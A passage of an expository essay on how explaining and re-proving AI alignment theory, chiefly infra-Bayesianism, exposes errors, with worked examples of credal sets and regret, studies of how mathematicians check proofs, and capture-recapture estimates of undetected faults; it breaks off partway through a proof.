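# Explaining and re-proving alignment theory as a way to find its errors

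## What are these theories, and who has checked their proofs?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that uses mathematics to study idealised agents. Its researchers try to prove, under stated assumptions, that an agent of a certain design will learn certain things, or will never lose more than a certain amount, however complicated its surroundings. The three theories relevant here are infra-Bayesianism, logical induction and natural latents. Most of the work on them appeared in long forum posts or preprints that few people can check. Other people have since written distillations, which explain existing research in a way that is easier to understand, and some of them found mistakes in the original work while doing so.

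Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, discussed why proofs matter to her on the podcast AXRP in 2021. She said that if researchers want alignment to be provable in some mathematical model, the model has to cope with a world more complicated than anything the agent can represent. Such a proof is worth having only if it is correct, and ordinary use does little to expose a mistake in it. An engineer who gets a training algorithm's convergence rate wrong will see the error when the algorithm runs, but no such run can expose a false theorem about an ideal agent with an infinite future.

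Experiments have tested little of infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent, almost six years after the main posts. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes in which the situation is the same every round. When nothing is ambiguous, the agent's belief updates should reduce to Bayes' rule, and a sanity check confirmed that they do. Such a test can catch a bad definition in a small case but can't verify a theorem about limits, so for most of the theory somebody has to read the proofs.

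### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as observations come in. The strongest guarantees for such agents assume that the true environment is on the list, which learning theorists call realizability. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example where it is not. Her agent assumes that it is watching flips of a coin with some fixed unknown bias, so after h heads in n flips it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. After those tails it gives heads a probability of 6/17, and sixteen heads follow. Each run is twice as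 long as the last, so the predictions never converge.

The real world can't be on the list, because it contains the agent and much else that is at least as complex. Kosoy and Appel therefore use hypotheses that constrain part of the world and leave the rest open. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite string of bits in which every second bit is zero. The hypothesis that every second bit is zero is true and useful whatever the other bits are, even if no computer could generate them.

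### Two levers and an adversary

Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) introduces the standard theory with a bird that steps on levers and receives either seeds or nothing. Two levers are enough to show how infra-Bayesianism differs. The bird's loss is 1 when it gets nothing and 0 when it gets seeds. Lever B gives nothing with probability exactly 0.40. The bird knows only that lever A's probability of giving nothing is between 0.30 and 0.45 and may change from one press to the next.

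That interval is a small credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions used when no single distribution can be justified. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its endpoints, which guarantees that a worst distribution exists. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may be a fairly good description of the objects it handles, but describing the people around it requires a set of distributions.

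The agent evaluates each action as if an adversary chose from the set. Appel and Kosoy's nickname for this adversary is Murphy. Write P(ℓ) for the expected value of the loss ℓ under a distribution P. The worst-case expected loss of a credal set C is then

W(C) = max P(ℓ) over all P in C.

The worst-case expected loss is 0.45 for lever A and 0.40 for lever B, so an infra-Bayesian bird steps on B. A Bayesian bird that spread its belief evenly over the interval would expect a loss of 0.375 from lever A and choose A instead.

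An agent that acts many times needs the same idea for whole histories. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. A law Λ is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis: it assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over complete histories. (In the 2020 posts the term was "belief function".) The total loss of a history discounts later rounds by a factor γ between 0 and 1,

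L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …),

so that L always stays between 0 and 1, and a γ close to 1 describes an agent with a long horizon. Worst-case expected loss and regret are then

W(π, Λ) = max μ(L) over all μ in Λ(π),

Reg(π, Λ) = W(π, Λ) − min W(π′, Λ) over all policies π′.

Regret is how much more the agent loses than the best policy would have lost under the same law. Law 1 is the situation described so far, and Law 2 is the same except that lever A gives nothing with a probability between 0.10 and 0.20. A bird that always steps on the same lever gets these results:

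| | Worst-case loss, Law 1 | Regret, Law 1 | Worst-case loss, Law 2 | Regret, Law 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The benchmark is the worst case, not what actually happens. If Law 1 holds and lever A actually fails only 30% of the time, the bird on lever B has no regret, although it loses 0.10 more per press than it had to. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark because, in some families of problems, regret against the best action in hindsight has a lower bound that is exponential in the horizon.

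Neither fixed choice works under both laws, but a bird that experiments can do well under either. A set of laws is learnable if there is one family of policies, with a policy for each γ, such that

Reg(π, Λ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every law Λ in the set.

Suppose γ = 0.999999 and the bird tries lever A a thousand times. If fewer than a quarter of the presses fail, it stays with A permanently; otherwise it switches to B. Under Law 1, each press fails with probability at least 0.30, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of a misleading trial is below 1%, whatever Murphy does. The chance is also below 1% under Law 2, where each press fails with probability at most 0.20. The thousand trial presses carry about a thousandth of the total weight. Regret is below 0.0004 under Law 1 and below 0.0014 under Law 2, and both go to zero if the trial period grows with the horizon but more slowly than it.

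Not every set of laws is learnable. Gelb borrows an environment from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter in which going left on the first move leads to heaven, with loss 0 forever, and going right leads to hell, with loss 1 forever. A second environment reverses the directions. An ordinary environment counts as a law whose credal sets have one member each, so these two environments form a set of laws. An agent that goes left with probability q has regret 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second, so at least one of the regrets is one half or more, however long the horizon. A state like this hell is usually called a trap.

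The more recent papers use rewards, which swaps every maximum and minimum. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) define the value of an arm x under a hypothesis h as v(x) = min P(r) over all P in h(x), where r is the reward. The value V of the hypothesis is the largest v(x). Regret over T rounds is T·V minus the expected total reward. With a reward of 1 for seeds, lever A has a value of 0.55 under Law 1 and lever B has a value of 0.60, so V is 0.60.

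### Why the original objects are more complicated

Credal sets are enough to choose a policy in advance, but difficulties arise when the agent updates partway through. This is why the 2020 posts are much more complicated than the example above. Appel and Kosoy illustrate this with two environments in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which environment it is in, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty.

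Before the flip, the best policy is to always say "tails". It earns 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5, while answering with the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent only conditions each environment on that result, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To regain one, it has to remember what it would have earned had the coin landed tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those amounts added in, "tails" again guarantees 0.5 and "heads" 0.25.

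So the basic object becomes a pair, which Aryal and colleagues write as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is the remembered amount. The pair assigns a reward function f the value λμ(f) + b. The 2020 posts also let the measure take negative values in intermediate steps. Every familiar fact about probability, from expectations to Bayes' theorem, then needs a new statement and a new proof.

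### Logical induction and natural latents

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a theory of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical sentences it cannot yet prove or refute. A logical inductor assigns them so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it without limit. In *Job Offering*, Abram Demski (2022) notes that logical induction, like infra-Bayesianism, has the advantage of not requiring the true hypothesis to be among those considered. Demski adds that it bounds errors of prediction, but that errors of decision look hard to bound.

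Natural latents is a theory by John Wentworth and David Lorell about when agents with different models of the world will have concepts that translate into one another. A natural latent is a hidden variable that makes the parts of a system independent given its value and that an observer can recover from each part alone. For example, a coin's bias is approximately a natural latent for two long batches of its flips.

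### How the 2020 sequence came out

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of an attempt at distillation, as Appel, who posts as Diffractor, recounts in the series' opening post, Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). The plan was to gather Kosoy's scattered writings on what she then called incomplete models into one short post. When Appel and Kosoy worked through the details, the construction "didn't really work", and Kosoy then came across a more general one that did. This is a small piece of evidence that explaining a theory can find errors in it, though here the explainer was working with the theory's author.

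Five months of joint work followed. Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote everything up and filled in the proof sketches. They posted the result on the forum LessWrong on 26 and 27 August 2020, as an introduction, two long technical posts and five separate posts of proofs. The introduction names three people who read drafts. Alex Mennen's feedback made the text much easier to understand, and John Maxwell and a user named Turntrout helped with editing. Mennen may well have checked some of the mathematics, but the acknowledgement mentions only help with clarity.

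Appel and Kosoy expected readers to find their posts difficult. They compared the posts to a mathematics textbook, where each concept builds on earlier ones, and invited people with the right background to a group read-through on a Discord server, where the two would answer questions. Such a group can clear up many unclear steps. But access was by private message, so later readers cannot tell from the posts which proofs the group worked through or what it found.

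There is little public record of anyone checking the proofs. On LessWrong's index page for *Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction and the two technical posts have a combined estimated reading time of 82 minutes and 89 comments. The five proof posts have a combined estimated reading time of 153 minutes and no comments. People may have read the proofs and raised problems on Discord or under the main posts, but anyone who checked a proof left no comment on the post containing it.

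Other people began publishing explanations within months. The same index lists one by Adam Shimi from January 2021, another by Thomas Larsen from May 2022, and later a video series, a set of exercises and a critical review. One of the original authors also commented under the introduction that they could by then explain many of the follow-up posts better by starting from scratch.

Appel and Kosoy have since added a note at the top of their introduction advising newcomers not to start there. They write that the notation is obsolete and that they did not design the posts for teaching. They recommend Gelb's 2025 sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. It has five parts and begins with the motivation and a summary of ordinary reinforcement learning. The third part introduces credal sets and laws, and the fifth introduces the more general objects. Four of the parts have their own proof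 sections, and some of the proofs are of results already proved in 2020.

Gelb is not one of the theory's authors, but she has ties to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned her first part, and she continued the work at CORAL, Kosoy and Appel's research group. She thanks Kosoy for comments and for the mathematical examples. Unlike most outsiders, she had someone to ask when a step was unclear, but this also makes it more likely that she adopted the authors' view of what a theorem means. According to Appel and Kosoy, the old sequence, which newcomers are told to avoid, still contains results that appear nowhere else.

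### Four kinds of check

Suppose a forum post claimed to prove that every pair of laws is learnable. The claim is false, because the pair consisting of heaven and hell is not learnable. Whether anyone would notice the error depends on what a person has to do to check the proof.

Someone writing a distillation has to explain the claim to a reader, which means restating the definitions and finding an example, but they don't have to prove anything. The claim holds in the example with two levers, so a writer who chose it would pass the claim on with more confidence. If they happened to choose an example with a trap instead, they would have a counterexample.

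Independent re-derivation is more demanding, because someone other than the authors must prove a known result from its assumptions without help. The argument will eventually need a trial period, as with the thousand presses of lever A, and the prover must show that little is lost during it. They can't show this if a single action can be irrevocable, so they discover the missing assumption. When the theorem is true, however, the method can miss a gap in the original proof, because a prover who finds a different route may never examine the step that contains it.

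In formal review, a journal, conference or funder chooses referees to judge whether the work is sound, new and interesting enough. Referees usually have a deadline, and they largely decide for themselves how closely to follow a long proof. The forum posts of 2020 did not need a referee's approval, but infra-Bayesian work has begun to go through formal review. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper by Aryal and colleagues.

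For a computer-checked proof, somebody has to write every definition and step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then verifies each inference. The program would reject any proof of the false claim, but it cannot verify that the formal definitions match the intended ones. Learnability requires one family of policies that works for every law in the set. If the person writing the definition required only that each law have some family that works for it, the claim would become true and almost trivial, since each law has a best policy with zero regret. The program would accept a proof of this altered claim, and a person would still have to compare the two definitions to find the mistake.

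## What counts as an error, and how can a check be measured?

A definition can be wrong, as the altered definition of learnability was. Other mistakes make a theorem false, or leave it true but unproved. No single check is good at finding all of these mistakes, so it helps to separate them into five kinds.

### Five kinds of fault

A false theorem is a stated result that has a counterexample. One example is the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. It holds for the first forty values, but n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who checked only a dozen small cases could wrongly conclude that the claim is true.

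A missing assumption is a condition that a result needs but its statement omits. Euler's formula for a solid with V vertices, E edges and F flat faces is V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 because it has a hole. Strictly speaking, the unqualified formula is also a false theorem, but the separate label is useful because a reader can repair the formula by restricting it to convex solids.

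A proof gap is a step that does not follow as written, whether or not the theorem is true. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, used a short argument that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. It goes directly from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The conclusion is right, but only because 3 is prime. The same step fails with 4 in place of 3, since 4 divides 6 × 6 but not 6.

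An overstated reading is a claim in the prose that goes beyond what the theorem proves. For example, 1/ln n tends to zero as n grows, but a writer who adds that it soon becomes negligible has overstated the result, because n needs 44 digits before 1/ln n falls below 0.01. The same mistake is easy to make with learnability, which is defined by regret tending to zero, without specifying how long the horizon has to be before regret is small.

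An unclear step is a correct step or definition that a competent reader cannot follow from the text. For example, log 8 = 3 is true for logarithms to base 2, but if the text never gives the base, a reader who assumes natural logarithms gets about 2.08 and cannot see why the step is correct.

The table shows which faults each of the four checks can find in principle.

| Fault | Distillation | Independent re-derivation | Formal review | Computer-checked proof |
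|---|---|---|---|---|
| False theorem | If an example contradicts it | Yes, since no valid proof exists | If a referee tests the claim or follows the proof | Yes |
| Missing assumption | If an example violates it | Yes | If a referee tests the claim or follows the proof | Yes |
| Proof gap | If the writer rewrites the proof in full | If the prover takes the original route | If a referee follows that step | If the formal proof takes the original route |
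| Overstated reading | Yes | If the prover compares the theorem with the prose | Yes | No |
| Unclear step | Yes | If the prover consults the original | Yes | No, but the person formalising it may notice |

Even a "yes" is no guarantee. Someone who fails to prove a false theorem may blame their own ability and move on.

The boundaries also depend on the reader. Weber told eight mathematicians that the argument about 3 came from a student on an introductory proof course. Five called it invalid, two called it valid, and one declined to judge. All eight knew the theorem about primes that would fill the gap, but they didn't know whether the student was entitled to use it. The same difficulty arises with a new theory, because few people share enough background to agree on which facts need no proof.

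### Why rewriting might find what reading misses

People who read a proof can let a step pass without working it out. Weber asked the same eight mathematicians to think aloud as they judged up to eight arguments in number theory, a field none of them did research in. Together they had to judge 225 claims. They accepted 122 immediately and without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about 6. For the remaining 77, they worked out some reason to believe the claim. The reason was a proof in 15 cases, an informal argument in 33, and only examples in 19. The other 10 reasons fitted no category.

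Some of the examples readers used to check claims were weak evidence. One reader accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 always leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 when a is even after checking only that 3² + 1 = 10. Another tested a formula with n = 8, although the proof had already assumed that n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Both claims were true, but the same habit would have led readers to accept the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Weber's readers spent at most twenty minutes on any one proof, whereas a referee or a collaborator may spend weeks.

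Writing a proof out again makes it harder to skip a step. For example, the argument that 3 divides n whenever it divides n² can be rewritten in terms of prime factors. If 3 appears e times in the factorisation of n, it appears 2e times in that of n². Since 3 divides n², 2e is at least 1, so e is at least 1 and 3 divides n. The same argument fails for 4, which is 2 × 2. If 4 divides n², then 2 appears at least twice in the factorisation of n², and therefore at least once in that of n, but 4 divides n only if 2 appears at least twice. Rewriting the proof has supplied the missing step and shown that it uses the fact that 3 is prime.

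Choosing definitions can expose a fault in a similar way. Anyone explaining Euler's formula has to say what a solid is, and so decide whether a picture frame is one. Looking for a good example also leads a writer to special cases, such as the smallest or the most symmetrical, that someone following the general argument has no reason to consider. None of this helps if the writer copies "it is easy to see that" from the original without working out the step.

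### Proofs as messages

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), written in a dispute about computer programs, makes the best-known argument for retelling proofs. It argues that a written proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. A mathematician first explains the proof to colleagues and drops it if nobody finds it believable. Otherwise, it circulates as a draft and then goes to referees. Readers who believe the published version restate it in their own terms. Others generalise the result, use it in larger proofs or apply it in another branch of mathematics. Confidence grows with each success, and the theorem may change along the way. Mathematicians reformulated Euler's formula for almost two hundred years before it reached a stable form.

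De Millo and colleagues also describe a case in which American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results. The two groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's, although both had a strong reason to look for one. A third group then produced another proof, which supported the American result. The Japanese result was therefore probably false, even though nobody had found the faulty step in its proof.

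Most theorems get much less attention. The paper cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and adds that most are ignored. Long and unattractive proofs are the least likely to be read. On this view, the five proof posts of 2020 had earned little public confidence because they had no comments, and later distillations and re-derivations deliberately supply the missing retellings. But the argument explains how mathematicians come to believe a theorem, and they can also believe a false proof. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

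De Millo and colleagues argued against proving programs correct by long chains of formal logic. They predicted that this would fail because nobody would read, retell or reuse such proofs. Several replies appeared in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct. He pointed out that the journal's policy on publishing programs had rules about indentation and comments but did not require authors to show that a program was correct.

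Maurer, who worked on program verification, replied that nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces either, and people trust the compiler anyway. Maurer also distinguished whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification describes what its users wanted. Only the first can be formally proved. A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification didn't rule that out. Someone who formalises the wrong definition of learnability makes the same kind of mistake in the specification.

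Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could point to verified compilers and hardware components and to a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem. They agreed that people develop proofs socially but saw no conflict with formal verification. The prediction about programs had failed by then. The account of how ordinary proofs gain acceptance held up better, though it assumes that the people who accept a proof have looked at it closely.

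### How closely do mathematicians look?

Many mathematicians say they often don't check published proofs. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report a survey of 118 active researchers. They asked whether it was not uncommon for respondents to believe a proof because it appeared in an academic journal, and 72% said it was. For being very confident in a proof in a journal because they trusted its author, the figure was 83%. In the same survey, 74% said they sometimes read a published proof to understand it better without checking whether it was correct. Referees were more divided. In a survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% agreed that a trusted author's name could make them very confident in a manuscript under review, and 41% disagreed.

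Experiments give weaker support for the influence of names. Weber and colleagues describe one in which 190 mathematicians rated the persuasiveness of an argument from 0 to 100. Half were told that it came from a textbook by the famous mathematician J. E. Littlewood, and their average rating was more than 17 points higher than the others'. However, the argument was not a proof, and the effect disappeared with deductive proofs, possibly because those were simple. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments. They judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a student or a fellow mathematician.

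Mathematicians do not always describe their own reading accurately. Several of Weber's participants said that they first get an overview of a proof and then check it line by line. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) recorded the eye movements of experts reading whole research papers and individual proofs within them, and found no evidence of skimming. The survey percentages above may also be a poor guide to how people read.

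Mathematicians who check a proof can still disagree about whether to accept it. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 researchers about a single argument in undergraduate calculus and found opinion substantially divided (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

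*On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found more agreement when 94 mathematicians were shown five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods, but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. The results are compatible if mathematicians mostly agree about ordinary proofs but differ over how much an author may leave out.

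Judgements of clarity vary too. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess one proof and found widespread disagreement about how precise and intricate it was. Two careful readers could therefore list different unclear steps in the same post without either being wrong. A count of false theorems is more reliable, because anyone can check a counterexample.

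### Estimating the faults that nobody found

A check's detection rate is the number of faults it found divided by the number the text contained. Nobody knows the second number for a real text. A distiller who finds four faults in a long post has a detection rate of 80% if the post contained five and 10% if it contained forty.

Two independent readers make an estimate possible. Pólya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, considered two people who read the same proof sheets separately. Suppose reader A finds a faults, reader B finds b, and c of these are the same. Reader A has then caught c of the b faults that B found. If A catches all faults at that rate, and m is the unknown total,

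a/m = c/b, so m = ab/c.

If reader A finds 6 faults, reader B finds 5, and 3 of them are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together the readers found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8, so about 2 remain unseen. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the unseen number as (a − c)(b − c)/c, where a and b are the readers' counts and c is the number both found. This is also 2. A's estimated detection rate is 60% and B's is 50%.

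The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Demographers had the same estimate by 1949, as a reader pointed out in a reply to Pólya, reproduced in Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*.

The estimate is unstable when the counts are small. If the two readers had found 2 faults in common instead of 3, the estimate would be 15, and with 4 in common it would be 7.5. With none in common, the formula divides by zero, as another of Pólya's correspondents noted.

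A more serious problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose a text contains ten easy faults, which each reader finds with probability 0.8, and ten hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each of the two readers finds 9 faults, and they have 6.5 in common. With those averages, the formula gives 81/6.5, or about 12.5 faults, of which about one is still unseen. The text actually contains 20, and on average 8.5 are still unseen. The estimate is too low because the readers mostly find the same easy faults.

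In general, let p be the chance that a reader finds a given fault, the same for both readers but different from fault to fault. For a text with many faults, the estimate settles near

m × (mean of p)² / ((mean of p)² + variance of p).

The estimate equals the true number m only if the variance is zero, meaning that every fault is equally easy to find. Otherwise it is too low. Two readers who compare notes will also find more of the same faults than independent readers would, which lowers the estimate further. Readers who look for different things can raise it. If one checks only the algebra and the other only the prose, they may find almost none of the same faults, and the formula will then give a huge number of unseen faults.

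Tests on real software inspections, where several people search the same document for defects, support the first worry. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the method could substantially underestimate the number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) reached a similar conclusion about small teams and recommended models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. Few proofs in agent foundations have likely had four independent checkers, so an estimate of two unseen faults is better read as at least two and probably more.

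Researchers can avoid the unknown denominator by planting errors and counting how many of them referees notice. They can also count theorems. If someone re-proves ten theorems and finds one false, 10% of the theorems examined were false. But that figure measures how often the text is wrong, not what share of its errors the checker finds.

### Faults missing from the public record

All these calculations need a list of the faults that each reader found, and much of that information never becomes public. Authors can correct a forum post without saying what they changed. Faults found before publication can also go unreported. De Millo and colleagues mention that the first joint paper by G. H. Hardy and Littlewood, presented in 1911, was never printed because they discovered that its proof was wrong. A distiller can also remove a fault by stating the correct version, and someone who reads only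 the new explanation will not know that the old one was different.

Other readers write to the authors privately, or ask in a group such as the Discord server where Appel and Kosoy answered questions. Some give up. One of Weber's mathematicians said that if they couldn't understand a step in an unfamiliar field, they would probably just assume that a printed result was true. A reader like that leaves no comment, and neither does someone who suspects a mistake but isn't confident enough to say so. So unclear steps are probably the most under-reported fault.

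The record can also make checking look more productive than it is. Someone who works through fifty pages and finds nothing wrong has less to post than someone who finds a counterexample. A few of the reported faults will also be misunderstandings, which an author may not answer.

A capture-recapture estimate can still work when readers under-report. If readers A and B each report a random half of what they found, their lists shrink on average from 6 and 5 faults to 3 and 2.5, and the overlap shrinks from 3 to 0.75. The formula still gives 10, though with such small numbers any single estimate could be far off. A comment thread causes a bigger problem, because people rarely post a fault that someone else has already reported. If B reads A's comments first and adds only new faults, the public lists have 6 and 2 faults with no overlap, and the formula gives no estimate. The same happens if the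 authors fix the six faults A found before B reads the paper.

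## What did outsiders find when they re-proved infra-Bayesian theorems?

The explanations of infra-Bayesianism published since 2020 differ in how much they prove. Adam Shimi's overview from January 2021 mostly summarises, while Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence has complete proof sections. None of the explainers discussed here reported a false theorem in the five proof posts of 2020. They did report steps they could not follow, two explainers supplied an assumption the original had omitted, and the explainers also made mistakes of their own.

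### Shimi's overview

Shimi wrote for readers who wanted an overview of the theory before reading the original posts. He said he would not explain every proof, partly because he was not sure he understood them all. Kosoy and Appel answered his questions and commented on the text.

The few results Shimi did prove concern the sets that replace credal sets in the 2020 theory. Each element of such a set is a pair, made up of a measure and a remembered amount. The sets have to meet several conditions, and Shimi showed that some of them, including convexity, don't affect the agent's decisions. If two pairs give a policy the values 0.3 and 0.5, any mixture of them gives a value in between, so adding every mixture to the set leaves the worst case at 0.3.

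He also named three places where he had trouble:

- A belief function assigns a set of pairs to each policy. The 2020 post never states outright that this set is an infradistribution, the theory's replacement for a probability distribution, so Shimi had to work it out from a list of conditions.
- Another condition confines the most important pairs to a compact region. Shimi did not know exactly where the proofs need it, and asked readers to accept it as a mathematical convenience.
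- Pseudocausality limits how far an environment may depend on the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do, so the contents plainly depend on the policy. Shimi could not see at first why a version with transparent boxes and an imperfect predictor is pseudocausal. The reason is that an imperfect predictor leaves both a full and an empty box possible, so two different policies always have some chance of revealing their difference. The condition only restricts environments in which they have none.

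These are all unclear steps. Shimi resolved two of them and left the compactness condition unexplained.

One of Shimi's own explanations is wrong as written. The theory lets a set grow by adding objects to its points, and these objects may contain negative measure if the remembered amount is large enough to cover it. Shimi justified this by saying that the new points have strictly more measure. An object with measure −1 on one outcome and a remembered amount of 1 is a counterexample, because adding it reduces the measure. Growing the set still never makes the worst case worse, because an added object can't contribute a negative amount while utilities stay between 0 and 1. If the outcome in the counterexample is worth 0.7, for instance, the object contributes −0.7 + 1 = 0.3.

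### Looking for a phone in the dark

*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* applies a single formula from the theory, the update rule, to someone looking for a phone in a dark room. The searcher has two prior distributions over the phone's position and no probabilities for which is correct. Then a red light blinks on the right. The rule contains a function g, the value the agent assigns to cases the observation rules out.

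With g = 0, the blogger's simulation looked much like Bayes' rule applied to each prior separately. With g = 1, the prior that had predicted the light badly gained a lot of mass. The blogger concluded that an agent who cares about what the evidence makes unlikely will be extremely sensitive to outliers, and might restart the search at the slightest sign of trouble.

The post proves no theorems, and the blogger acknowledges its simplifications in footnotes. A proper infradistribution would have to satisfy more conditions, and the two bell curves would have to end at some finite distance. The blogger also admitted to not understanding the first part of Appel and Kosoy's argument for including g after reading it at least twice.

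A smaller version of the example gives the opposite result. Suppose the light appears on the right with probability 0.9 if the phone is there, and with probability 0.1 if the phone is on the left (somebody else's phone might be blinking). The searcher earns 1 for looking on the correct side after seeing the light, 0 for looking on the wrong side, and g if the light never appears. Let q be the probability of looking right after seeing the light. The expected earnings are then:

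| | Phone on the right | Phone on the left | Best q in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 0.9q | 0.1(1 − q) | 0.1 |
| g = 1 | 0.1 + 0.9q | 0.9 + 0.1(1 − q) | 0.9 |

With g = 1, the searcher follows the light nine times out of ten. It strangely sticks to the hypothesis that predicted badly when g = 0, and usually looks on the left.

The original rule agrees with this table. In *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, one of the five proof posts of 2020, an update keeps only the part of the measure that fits the observation, adds the value of the rest to the remembered amount, then shifts and rescales the result. The measures of the two hypotheses have masses in the ratio 9 to 1 whether g is 0 or 1. With g = 1, the remembered amount grows for the left-hand hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis less useful to Murphy, who wants the agent to earn little. The blogger adds a term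 called ϰ for the cases that the evidence rules out and apparently counts it as part of the density, which would explain why the hypothesis seemed to gain mass. The warning about outliers is therefore overstated, and it comes from the blogger's explanation, not from Appel and Kosoy.

### A redistillation and its commenters

Another writer later condensed the theory into a 28-page PDF with new notation, for readers who know some topology, linear algebra and measure theory. The writer complained that the 2020 sequence's notation was often unclear and sometimes missing.

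One reader, who could follow neither the original nor the new version, asked whether it would be enough to keep a convex set of distributions, discard those that the observations rule out, and choose by the lowest expected value among the rest. The reader suspected that this was wrong but didn't know why. The example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS shows that it fails because, after the coin lands heads, the agent has forgotten what it would have earned after tails. The phone blogger had missed essentially the same point, so two readers independently had trouble with the same unclear step.

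Another commenter corrected a misprint in a definition and then asked about a remark on measure theory. The writer had said that no reasonable theory can assign a size to every subset of an interval, which is a standard fact, but had given a faulty argument for it. The writer grouped together numbers between 0 and 1 that differ by a rational number, then argued that if every group had size zero, the whole interval would have size zero, and if every group had the same positive size, the interval would be infinitely large. Sizes can only be added this way for countably many groups, and the commenter could not see why there would be only countably many. The writer conceded that there are uncountably many.

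To repair the fault they had found, the commenter then suggested grouping numbers that differ by an irrational number. The writer agreed that this would also work, but it doesn't. Both 0.1 and 0.2 differ from √2/2 by an irrational number, so all three would be in one group, yet 0.1 and 0.2 differ by a rational number. The usual proof takes one number from each of the original groups and shifts the resulting set by every rational number, wrapping round at 1, which gives countably many copies of equal size that fill the interval.

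### One theorem, three proofs

Two outsiders went further and re-proved a central theorem of the learning theory. If a set of laws is learnable, some family of policies learns them all, but an agent designer may not know which one. The theorem shows that if the set is countable and the designer chooses a prior that gives every law some weight, the policy that does best on average under that prior learns every law in the set.

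Let the laws be Λ₀, Λ₁, Λ₂ and so on, and let ζᵢ be the weight of Λᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The average regret of a policy π is

Avg(π) = ζ₀Reg(π, Λ₀) + ζ₁Reg(π, Λ₁) + ζ₂Reg(π, Λ₂) + …

For each γ, let π\* be a policy that minimises the weighted average of the worst-case losses W(π, Λᵢ). Regret is the worst-case loss minus an amount that does not depend on π, so π\* also minimises Avg(π). The proof then has four steps.

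1. Because the set is learnable, there is a family of policies π′, one for each γ, whose regret tends to zero under every law.
2. The average regret of π′ also tends to zero. Given any small ε, finitely many laws carry all but ε/2 of the weight. Regret is at most 1, so the remaining laws contribute at most ε/2. For γ close enough to 1, regret is below ε/2 under each of the finitely many laws, so together they contribute less than ε/2 as well.
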